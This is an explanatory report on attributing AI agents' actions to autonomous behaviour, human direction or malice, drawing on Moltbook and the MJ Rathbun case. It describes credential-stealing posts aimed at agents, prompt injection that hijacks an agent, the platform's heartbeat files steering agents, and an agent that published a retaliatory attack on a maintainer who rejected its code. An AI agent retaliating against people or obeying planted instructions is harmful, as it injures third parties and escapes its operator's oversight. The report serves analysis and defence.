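# Attributing the actions of AI agents: autonomous, human-directed and malicious behaviour on shared platforms

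## What attribution means when an AI agent acts, and why it matters

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as posting, browsing or running code, over many steps. Many agents now share sites and services with people and with one another. When an agent posts a message, changes a file or breaks into a server, onlookers can usually see the account name and the action, but not who set the agent up, whether a person told it to take that action, or whether anyone wanted the result. Attribution means establishing which agent did something, who runs it, and what or who caused the act.

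### The parties and what each can see

Suppose a post on a forum for agents recommends a command and describes it as a backup routine. Any agent that runs the command also sends its owner's passwords to a remote server. Posts roughly like this exist. *When Agents Talk*, by the research firm 10a Labs (2026), examined 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and classified 3,378 as explicitly malicious. The malicious posts included attempts to harvest credentials and instructions to run commands on the host machine.

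An agent's operator, the person or organisation that set it up and runs it, is in the best position to know what happened. The operator has the agent's configuration files, the chat containing its instructions, and any log the program keeps. The model provider, the company that hosts the language model, can log the input and output each time the agent calls the model to produce text or choose a next step. The provider can link these logs to a customer's account but may not know where the output ended up. The platform, here the forum, has the post, the account, the access key and the time, but not the instructions that led to the post. The affected person, who has lost their passwords, can see only the public post and the damage.

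An investigator could also ask the agent. Its working memory may still hold the instruction that prompted the act, but its explanation is more text from the same model and shouldn't be treated as a confession. That leaves the operator with the fullest record, but also with the most to lose by handing it over if the act was deliberate. If the operator runs the model on their own hardware, no provider is involved, so there are no provider logs to check.

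Attributing an agent's action involves several questions, and an investigator may be able to answer one but not the next. The first is which account made the post, which the platform can look up. The second is which agent was behind the account. This is harder because there may be several agents, or none if a person used the agent's key to post by hand. The third is who operates the agent, and the platform may hold only an email address and little else. The fourth is what triggered the act, which could have been a person's order, a timer, something the agent had just read, or a step the model generated in pursuit of a broader goal. The last is whether anyone intended harm.

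### Autonomy and malice are separate scales

Whether an AI agent acted by itself is a separate question from whether somebody intended harm, so the same action can be both autonomous and malicious.

The first scale measures how far a person directed the act. At one end are human-directed acts, which a person specified or approved before the agent carried them out. At the other are autonomous acts, which no person specified or approved, though a person may have set up the agent and given it a general task. Much of what agents do falls in between, as when an operator says "post something about backups today" or approves a draft without reading it. 10a Labs call the usual condition on Moltbook "delegated agency": people write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent then keeps producing text and reacting to other agents without further orders. Probably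 no agent there would count as autonomous if the word meant free of all human influence, so it is more useful to classify each act by whether a person specified or approved it.

The second scale is malice, and it applies to people. It runs from no ill intent, through indifference to an obvious risk, to a wish to do harm. Whether a model could itself intend harm is a separate dispute, but a model that keeps doing harmful things unprompted needs repair either way.

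The post with the fake backup command could have come about in any of these ways:

- The operator wrote the command, knows what it does and told the agent to post it. The act is human-directed and malicious.
- The operator told the agent to share a script that he uses himself, and has never noticed that it uploads his password file. The act is human-directed, without malice.
- The operator told the agent to collect other agents' passwords by any means it could find, and went to bed. The agent came up with the backup story. Nobody specified this act, so it is autonomous, and it is malicious all the same.
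- The operator asked for one helpful post a day, and the agent wrote a backup script with a bad mistake in it. The act is autonomous and nobody meant harm.
- An outsider hid an instruction in a web page, the agent read the page, and the agent posted the outsider's command.

In the last case, an outsider hijacks the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The operator did not order the post, but the outsider did, so calling the act "human-directed" is incomplete without saying which human directed it. The forum's readers would see the same words in all five cases.

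### What depends on the answer

Stopping an act requires the least knowledge of who is behind it. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv says of an agent that steps outside its permitted scope that "you should kill it", or at least ask somebody for a decision. That rule works whoever is behind the agent, which is important because the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says in the same article that an outside attacker's agent may not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. The company needs to know whose agent it was to decide what to do next. If it was an intruder's, the company has to look for other footholds in its network; if it was the company's own, someone has to correct its permissions.

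Even blocking an account can be a mistake when attribution is weak. On 17 October 2026 Meta's security system took down the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against US President Donald Trump, during a nationwide day of action to promote early voting. The account was unavailable for about 90 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, and the organisers had to wait longer to get back in. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the preceding 24 hours, according to The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone then said instead that a tool built on Anthropic's language model Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags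 at about four times the usual rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic. He apologised for the error but did not say which tool it was, who was operating it or what it was for. Meta had evidence that software was at work on the account, but this did not show that anyone was using the software to do harm.

If an outsider has hijacked an agent, or its operator has made an honest mistake, the useful response is to warn the operator, who may not know anything is wrong and can revoke the keys or fix the configuration. Whoever sends the warning needs a way to reach the operator. They also need to judge whether the operator is malicious, because a warning would give a malicious operator time to delete the evidence.

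If the agent instead acted autonomously and the cause lies in the model, banning one account achieves little, because other agents running on the same model may do the same thing in the same circumstances. The model's developer has to reproduce the behaviour and train or filter against it. But the developer first needs to be fairly sure that no person ordered the act, or it will look for a defect in a model that was following instructions.

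Prosecutors, by contrast, must identify a person, and for most serious crimes they must show what that person knew or intended. A government that suspects another state must also link the operator to that state, and a mistake could start a conflict with the wrong country. Alon Noy of the security company Astelia accepts in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that AI-assisted attacks might shift attention from attribution towards detection and prevention. He still thinks companies and governments need to know who was responsible when they decide how to handle an incident, as they would with a theft or a murder.

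Attribution also determines what an incident is evidence of. In Moltbook's first days, accounts on the site discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion with a crustacean theme and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. The manifestos are evidence about the models if agents produced them unprompted, but if people ordered them, they are evidence about what people think will get attention. A reader who has learned that the Moltbook panic rested mostly on staged or fake posts may also dismiss the next report of an agent acting alone, even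 if it is true.

10a Labs argue that it is not always necessary to know whether an agent or a person wrote a post. They write that their findings on malicious posts do not depend on it, because a post that steals passwords does so either way. This is correct for someone building a filter. But once the filter has caught a post, someone has to decide whom to contact, what to repair and what to conclude, and those decisions depend on whether an agent or a person wrote it.

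### What older methods took for granted

Investigators were attributing cyberattacks long before AI agents existed. They compare an attacker's habits, such as tools, servers, language and style, with those of known groups. Tim Chang of the technology company Thales tells IT Brew that this helps defenders understand attackers and anticipate their next moves. The method assumes that such habits are hard to fake. Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security says in the same article that a convincing false flag, an attack dressed up as someone else's, used to take considerable expertise and resources, and that AI can now help an attacker imitate another group's style, language and even infrastructure. Both work for companies that sell security products and neither gives a count of false flags made with AI, but the mechanism Saunders describes is plausible.

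Agents weaken the more basic assumption that someone intended the intrusion and that the investigator's job is to identify that person. An autonomous agent can break into a system while carrying out a task that its operator thought harmless. Identifying the operator is still useful in that case, but it does not explain the attack.

Research on social bots started from a different contrast. For a decade, researchers have looked for automated accounts on human social networks by their timing, language and patterns of connection. Li points out that these methods assume the distinction that matters is between human and bot, so they cannot carry over directly to a platform where all the participants are supposed to be AI agents. A perfect bot detector on such a platform would correctly label almost every account a bot, but this would not help identify which posts a person had ordered. The No Kings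 suspension suggests that telling humans from bots is becoming less useful on ordinary platforms too, now that a person with an honest purpose may have software do the reading.

### Moltbook

Most of the early research on this problem draws on Moltbook, partly because its design left all these questions open. Matt Schlicht, the head of an AI shopping start-up, created it in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. It opened on 28 January 2026. The site looks like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topical communities, and people may watch.

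Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant that its user instructs through a messaging app. Text files govern how the assistant behaves. SOUL.md sets out its personality, and MEMORY.md carries information from one session to the next. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) described how such an agent joined. A person sent the agent a link to a file of instructions on Moltbook's website. The agent followed the instructions, downloading several more files and registering an account through the site's API, the interface through which programs send the site commands. It then passed a "claim link" to the person, who posted a tweet to prove ownership. The site also issued the agent an API key, a secret string sent with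 its later requests to identify the account.

The instructions also had the agent add an entry to its heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent at set intervals to check a platform and decide whether to act. If four or more hours had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch another file from Moltbook's site and follow whatever it contained. Willison remarked that users had to hope the site's owner stayed honest and nobody compromised the site. Attribution therefore has to consider the platform as well as the operator, the model and the other agents, because the platform could prompt a great many agents to act at once.

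A post was a request to the API with a title, a text, a community and a key. Nothing in the request showed that a language model had written the text. Anyone with a key could type a message and send it in the same format, and it would appear as an agent's post.

Keys were easy to obtain. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service that a web page can query directly using a key written into the page's code. That key is meant to be public. Rules in the database, known as row-level security, protect the data by determining what a visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had not set them up. On 31 January 404 Media reported that the open database would let anyone take control of the site's agents and post whatever they wanted. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw, and 404 Media verified it independently, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration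 allowed takeover of AI agents*.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz independently found the same hole within minutes of starting to look. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists the exposed data: API keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. Visitors could also write directly to the database, even for a time after the first repair closed off the sensitive tables. Wiz's researcher proved this by replacing the text of a live post with his own notice. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after the first report. Li writes that the site was also offline for about 44 hours, and that every agent had to authenticate again when it returned on 3 February. For anything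 posted before then, it is unsafe even to assume that the account's own agent wrote it.

The database also listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Wiz found no limit on registrations, so a short program could create millions of accounts. It also found no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. From these findings, Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

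That goes somewhat further than the count supports. The ratio shows that the number of agents was inflated. The homepage that Willison captured for his post of 30 January listed 32,912 agents, so the total multiplied more than fortyfold in a couple of days. Most registered accounts also seem never to have written anything, since 10a Labs found posts from about 39,500 accounts in the first seventeen days. But a person who owns 88 agents may have ordered all of the agents' posts or none of them, and a table of owners doesn't show which.

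Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it would buy Moltbook. Judging by the company's statements, one attraction was identity verification. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah describing a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Most accounts still had no verified owner in the autumn. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that on 1 October Moltbook gave a figure of 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified link to a human. To make the link, the owner now confirms an email address and publishes a code on X. Before releasing a post, the site can also require a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and awkward for a person. A person can get round it by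 using a script to pass the puzzle to a model.

The magazine Exame collected 24,538 posts from Moltbook's launch to October and found that discussion had shifted from consciousness to engineering and security. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts sampled between June and September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest in the viral phase. Moltbook's documentation now recommends that agents check in every 30 minutes, which keeps an account active without a human command for each action but doesn't show who chose its subjects. Exame also found 651 comments that seemed to include the instructions or drafts behind them. Some began with a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. Such a note is good evidence that a model wrote the comment to an instruction, but it doesn't show whether a person had just typed the instruction or a program had been supplying it for months.

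## Why one action does not show whether a human ordered it

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Outsiders still cannot say for certain whether a person ordered the attack, although nearly everything the agent did was public, the programmer investigated the episode in detail, and the agent's operator later gave an account of it.

### The MJ Rathbun case

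Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Its volunteers work on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a "pull request". Willison (2026) recounts how an account named crabby-rathbun opened one to address an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible small gain in speed. Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and he had written up the issue for beginners to practise on.

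The agent, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February and says the agent had researched Shambaugh and accused him in the post of bias and "gatekeeping". PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh's complaint that the post "framed things in the language of oppression". About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

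At first nobody claimed the agent. In the second of his posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh took it as self-evident that an AI had generated and uploaded the text, but he didn't know what had prompted it. Someone might have told the agent to write the post, or put a standing instruction to retaliate into SOUL.md, its personality file. Alternatively, the behaviour might have developed from harmless instructions. The default SOUL.md contains lines such as "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", and the agent may rewrite the file itself. Shambaugh imagined an owner adding only that the agent was a "scientific coding specialist". An agent playing that part could treat a rejection as an attack on its identity, and responding with an indignant blog post would be consistent with the default instructions.

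Shambaugh asked for help plotting the agent's activity on GitHub, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to do it. Shambaugh then assembled fuller data, which showed 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack came eight hours in. He considered the continuous activity good evidence that the agent was running autonomously at the time, but he wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post. An agent can run unattended for most of three days and still receive one message in the seventh hour. In a March interview for Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026), Shambaugh said that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time, though clearly not all of it.

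The agent's own statements did not show whether a human had ordered the action. In a comment on GitHub, it wrote that its operator had told it not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers, but only after the incident. The same comment named its deployer as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself. Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight. A similar problem arises in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, about an agent that blogged in protest at its ban. The agent wrote "I chose them" of the articles it had contributed, but it could have generated that sentence even if its operator had supplied the list of topics.

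### What the operator's account settled

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. Shambaugh quoted the statement at length in his fourth post. The operator had set up an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent was to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, open pull requests and respond to issues. It was also to blog often so the operator could follow its work. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

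On this account, supervision consisted of messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only that it "should act more professional". The AI Incident Database's copy of the statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, which would reverse the clause's meaning.

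The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which includes "Your a scientific programming God!", "Don't stand down", "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech". It contains no instruction to attack anyone, and the heading "The Only Real Rule" is followed by "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, and this file has none.

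The operator's statement shows that someone controlled the agent's accounts, because whoever wrote it could upload to the agent's blog. Almost everything else in it depends on the operator's word. The agent had its own post describing its configuration, and the SOUL.md there matches the operator's copy apart from a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could publish on that blog too, so the two copies are not independent. Even a genuine file would not show whether the operator ordered the action, because the agent could edit it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or changed. A file of standing instructions also would not include what the operator typed into the chat that night. Shambaugh has no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub. He told Weiss that identifying the operator would require subpoenaing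 GitHub for an email address, then Google, and then perhaps following the trail further.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand, while posing as an agent. As evidence of autonomy, he cites the agent's later apology, the absence of further attacks, which would be odd for a troll, and the fact that the attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the blog. As evidence against autonomy, he cites the operator's anonymity, a half-hearted apology, and the operator's six-day delay in coming forward. A person may also have had a financial motive, since someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story going viral, although Shambaugh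 suspects that this was the work of opportunists.

Within the 75%, it is also unclear who wrote the combative lines. The misspelled ones read like a person's and others read like a model's. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator put in a few and the agent added more. If so, the agent attacked autonomously, and the operator was closer to indifferent than malicious.

Shambaugh also argues that whether a human ordered the action matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is now possible either way. A reader signing as "ag" objected under his second post that blurring the line between human and machine behaviour lets people pass off their own deliberate acts as a machine's mistake. Shambaugh is right about the danger to the next target, but the reader is more persuasive on what to do about this agent, since a spiteful operator requires a different remedy from a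 personality file that drifted.

### How a private instruction can reproduce any post

In a comment on Schneier's blog post about the case, *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg wrote that without seeing the prompt, nobody knows that the agent was autonomous. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point, using Moltbook as its example.

In the paper's model, every post has a hidden variable, z, which equals 0 if the agent generated the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. The paper acknowledges that real instructions range from "be helpful" to dictating a post's wording, time and place, but it uses only two values because a finer classification is hopeless if nobody can tell the extremes apart. Outsiders see only the observables, X, which are the post's text, its timing, the community it appears in, and the votes and replies it receives.

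Any post that an agent produced autonomously could also have been produced on a human's orders. An operator could have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at around that time. If a loose instruction would not reproduce the exact words, the operator could have dictated them. Votes and replies don't help distinguish the two cases, because they come from accounts that see only the post and not any private instruction behind it. The same X is therefore possible whether z is 0 or 1, and the paper concludes that nobody can determine z for a single post from X. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

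The paper labels this a conjecture and supports it with the construction just described, not a full proof. It also assumes that the agent's configuration stays hidden, and acknowledges that a platform could resolve part of the problem by disclosing system prompts, the standing instructions that configure an agent. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gives an example of what disclosure would reveal. One set of rules it prints, called GHOST, gives an agent "LIMITED autonomy" on Moltbook and tells it to prefer commenting to starting threads, avoid strong opinions, stay away from provocative posts and do nothing when in doubt. Someone who saw this agent ignore a heated argument could not tell that a person had ordered the restraint.

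Speed is the one exception. If an agent responds to a verifiable event sooner than any person could have composed and sent an instruction, the response is more likely to be autonomous. A slow response does not show that a human ordered it, because an autonomous agent may not have checked the site yet. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, found that the median time to a post's first comment on Moltbook was 55 seconds, which leaves a person very little time to notice the post, read it and tell an agent what to say.

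A fast response is good evidence that nobody typed an order after the event that prompted it, but much weaker evidence that nobody had specified that kind of act beforehand. An operator can write "hit back at anyone who rejects your code" into SOUL.md weeks in advance, and the agent can then retaliate within seconds of a rejection. Shambaugh considered a standing instruction to retaliate as one possible explanation in the Rathbun case.

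### What a telltale feature is worth

The construction proves that a directed post can always look like an autonomous one, but not that directed posts usually do. A fair coin and a weighted coin can both land heads, but heads is still some evidence about which coin was tossed. *Behind the Prompt* concludes that no method can attribute individual posts, which goes too far if it means that a single post carries no information about whether a human directed it.

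Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much information there might be. Suppose that some feature, perhaps a link to a product, appears in 60% of directed posts and 20% of autonomous ones. (The figures are invented.) Suppose also that half of all posts are directed. Then for a post with the feature:

P(directed | feature) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

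Among a thousand posts, half directed and half autonomous, the feature appears in 300 of the directed posts and 100 of the autonomous ones, so 300 of the 400 posts with the feature are directed. An investigator who finds the feature in a post therefore goes from even odds to odds of three to one that it was directed, because the feature is three times as common in directed posts (60%) as in autonomous ones (20%).

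Operators can change that ratio. If those who direct their agents learn to imitate autonomous posts, the feature will appear in 20% of directed posts as well, and the probability falls back to 50%. If only half of them do so, the rate among directed posts is 40% and the probability is 67%. The argument of Zerhoudi and colleagues applies to the limiting case, in which everyone who directs an agent disguises this perfectly. How close a real platform comes to that case depends on the operators' motives. Someone using agents to advertise a cryptocurrency may not care whether people know, but someone staging a robot uprising to share screenshots of it has a strong reason to hide the instruction.

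The starting odds are just as big a problem. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimated that 15–20% of active posters in its Moltbook data had some degree of human steering, and that most of the others were fully autonomous. Li put the autonomous share at 9.2% at the peak before the site's shutdown and 47.9% in the burst after it restarted. If 15% of posters are directed, the invented feature gives a 35% probability that a human directed the post. If 9.2% are autonomous and all the rest count as directed, which is surely too crude, the probability is 97%. An investigator could conclude that the same post was probably not directed by a human or that it almost certainly was, depending on which estimate they started from. Both estimates also rest largely on posting patterns, so neither can be used to independently check a method that relies on those patterns.

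Measuring the 60% and the 20% in practice requires a collection of posts already known to be directed or autonomous. Operators could label their own posts, but outsiders have no such collection, and public data does not supply the labels. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied a community whose busiest author produced 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes, which the paper calls consistent with substantial automation. The paper did not independently check that every account was non-human, and it limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like. Even an account confirmed to be automated may be posting from a list that a person wrote. Researchers can get true labels by running their own agents and recording every instruction, but those agents may not resemble the agents of operators who are selling something or hiding their involvement.

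MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity, fast research and marks of machine writing are strong evidence against a person having typed the posts by hand. They do little to show whether the agent acted on its own or under direction, because an agent told to "write something about this guy" would have worked through the same night, researched just as fast and written in the same style. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that the operator composed it in a word processor. This helps to show that a person wrote the statement and a model wrote the attack, but a person could still have ordered the attack. Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20 for autonomy over direction therefore rest mostly on the operator's denial, the agent's muddled comment and a judgement about how a troll would have behaved. Those odds may well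 be right, but the activity log supports them less than its prominence in the story suggests.

### Comparing groups of accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues had no labels for individual posts, so they compared groups. In principle, if 70% of one group's posts are human-directed and 30% of another's are, and direction affects behaviour, a large enough sample will reveal a difference between the groups even though no individual post can be classified. The paper cites the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average and tightens as the sample grows.

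Their data covers 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents over Moltbook's first 12 days, a little over half of everything posted in that time. They scored each agent on five signals: a verified email address (25% of the score), a link to an owner's outside account (25%), karma (reputation points, 20%), the ratio of followers to accounts followed (15%), and the ratio of comments to posts (15%). The top 40% of agents formed a "high-validation" group and the bottom 40% a "low-validation" group, with about 18,750 agents in each.

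| Measure | High-validation | Low-validation |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ratio (lower means more sustained activity) | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Spread of activity across communities | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Burstiness (more negative means more regular timing) | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| Consistency of style | 0.43 | 0.55 |

High-validation agents received more upvotes than low-validation agents, an average of 2.71 against 1.73, and were active in about twice as many communities. Replacing half of the training data for a model that predicts upvotes with data from low-validation agents lowered its accuracy score from 0.640 to 0.586, where 0.5 is guessing. Anyone choosing Moltbook data to learn from would benefit from filtering it by these signals.

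None of these account signals measures autonomy. A verified email address and a linked owner show that a person registered the agent properly, but that person might then dictate every post or never look at the site again. Karma and followers show that other accounts responded well to the agent's posts, which an operator could have written. According to the paper, group differences can emerge if the signals correlate with how much operators direct their agents, but it has no labelled posts to test whether they do. The Hoeffding bound quantifies the precision of the measured difference between two groups, but it can't show whether the groups differ in autonomy.

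The way the score is calculated may also explain some of the difference. An agent that posts once and stops has little chance to collect karma or followers, so such accounts will tend to fall in the lower group whatever their operators are doing. The timing result is ambiguous because more regular posting might come from an agent left alone on a timer, which would make the low-validation group the more autonomous one, or from a spammer's script repeating one person's message.

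The paper also found that 26.8% of posts matched patterns for private information such as credentials, locations or the operator's identity. It treats a match as a possible sign of human direction, and rightly says that the absence of one proves nothing. Even a match is weak evidence, because an agent with its owner's location in a memory file can mention it in a post that nobody ordered.

### Instructions from the platform

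Classifying actions as either "autonomous" or "human-directed" leaves out the platform itself, which is a major cause of what agents do on Moltbook. At each heartbeat, agents fetch heartbeat.md from the site, a checklist for reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The operator may never have read it. Moltbook's instruction files also include the advice to "be the friend who shows up".

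*Form Without Function* tested how much these files influence what agents do. Its dataset contains 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. The researchers used 41 archived copies of the files from the Wayback Machine to identify six changes to the instructions, then compared behaviour before and after. Hard constraints, such as limits on how often an agent may post, changed behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" or "stay on topic" had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist.

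The study traces three large shifts in activity to changes in the instructions. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February. On 11 and 12 February, new posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments dropped below 10,000. After 1 March, a redesign of the heartbeat file halved the daily number of posts. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead on a site this unstable, and the surge in comments began the day after Moltbook came back from its long outage, when agents were returning anyway. The contrast between advice and checklist is more persuasive, because the request stayed much the same and only its place in the files changed.

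If an agent suddenly started posting ten times as often on 11 February, the cause could be a change in Moltbook's instructions rather than new orders from its operator or a new preference the agent had developed. In that case, the posts would still be autonomous in the terms used here, because no person specified or approved them individually, even though a person at Moltbook had written the steps that produced them. The operator's configuration is private, but Moltbook publishes its instructions and an archive keeps old versions, so an outsider can check whether a change in behaviour coincides with a change in the files before blaming anyone.

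Posts that an agent reads on a platform may also affect its behaviour after it leaves. MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh lists this as one reason to think the agent may have gradually changed its own personality file. If it did, other agents' posts may have helped push it towards the attack.

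## Posting rhythm as evidence of human direction

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to separate human-directed agents from autonomous ones by looking at when an account posts instead of what it posts. Li released *The Moltbook Illusion* on 7 February 2026, ten days after Moltbook opened, and revised it five days later. Li mainly concluded that people had driven nearly all of the strange behaviour that made the site famous. Posting times can show that software was running an account, but they don't support Li's conclusion, because an agent running without human intervention can easily produce the rhythm that Li attributes to human direction.

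### The heartbeat and the coefficient of variation

Moltbook's January instructions set a four-hour heartbeat, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals. A person tells an agent to post whenever it suits them, which makes the intervals less regular.

Li measured the evenness of posting with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. An account with intervals of 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2 hours has a mean of 4 hours and a CoV of 0.04. An account with intervals of 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 14 hours also averages 4 hours, but its CoV is 1.45. Because the CoV is a ratio, an account that posts every two minutes can score the same as one that posts every four hours.

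Li left out comments, because an agent may comment as soon as another account mentions it, and scored only accounts with at least five posts. The revised paper covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts, or 17.6%, had posted often enough to classify.

| CoV | Li's label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
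| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and accounts scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). In the first version, five days earlier, Li scored 7,807 accounts with three or more posts and found 26.5% below 0.5 and 36.8% above 1.0.

Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out, although the first version's Methods also describe intervals between posts. The new minimum of five posts probably contributed. Three posts give only two intervals, and the CoV of two intervals can't exceed 1.0 using the population standard deviation, or 1.41 using the sample standard deviation. The first version's rule therefore made it hard for accounts with the shortest histories to count as human-influenced, whatever their operators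 were doing.

### How an untouched agent can look irregular

By Li's own description, an agent that wakes up browses the site and then decides whether to post. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, regardless of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then follows a geometric distribution, which has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives:

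CoV = √(1 − p)

The length of the heartbeat cancels out.

| Chance of posting at a heartbeat | Posts per day on a four-hour heartbeat | CoV |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.7 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.87 |

An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at half of them counts as "mixed", even if no person has intervened. Moltbook's checklist made posting optional, so many agents acting without human intervention probably posted too rarely to score below 0.5.

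Skipping posts at random can't push the coefficient of variation (CoV) above 1.0, but posting in bursts can. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and publishes three posts a minute apart has repeating intervals of 1, 1 and 238 minutes, which give a CoV of 1.40.

A long interruption can also make a regularly posting agent look human-influenced, and Moltbook's shutdown lasted about 44 hours. Over fourteen days (336 hours), an agent that posts every four hours except during the shutdown has 73 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean is 336/74 = 4.54 hours, the standard deviation is 4.62 hours, and the CoV is 1.02. Li's threshold would classify this agent as human-influenced, although its CoV would be zero without the shutdown. With the shutdown, the agent would need about nine weeks of posting on schedule for its CoV to fall below 0.5.

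Li could have avoided this by discarding the interval that spans the shutdown. The Methods section mentions only the exclusion of intervals under one second, to remove duplicate submissions. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), another study of Moltbook, had a 41.7-hour gap in its timeline and looked for a four-hour rhythm only within the longest unbroken stretch. Li has published the analysis code, so others could rerun the classification without the shutdown interval to see how much it affects the results.

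On 5 February, during the fourteen days Li studied, Moltbook also shortened the recommended interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes, according to the archived instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared in *Form Without Function*. If an agent posted at every check, for eight days at the old interval and five at the new one, the gaps between its posts would have a CoV of about 1.2 even if the site had never gone down.

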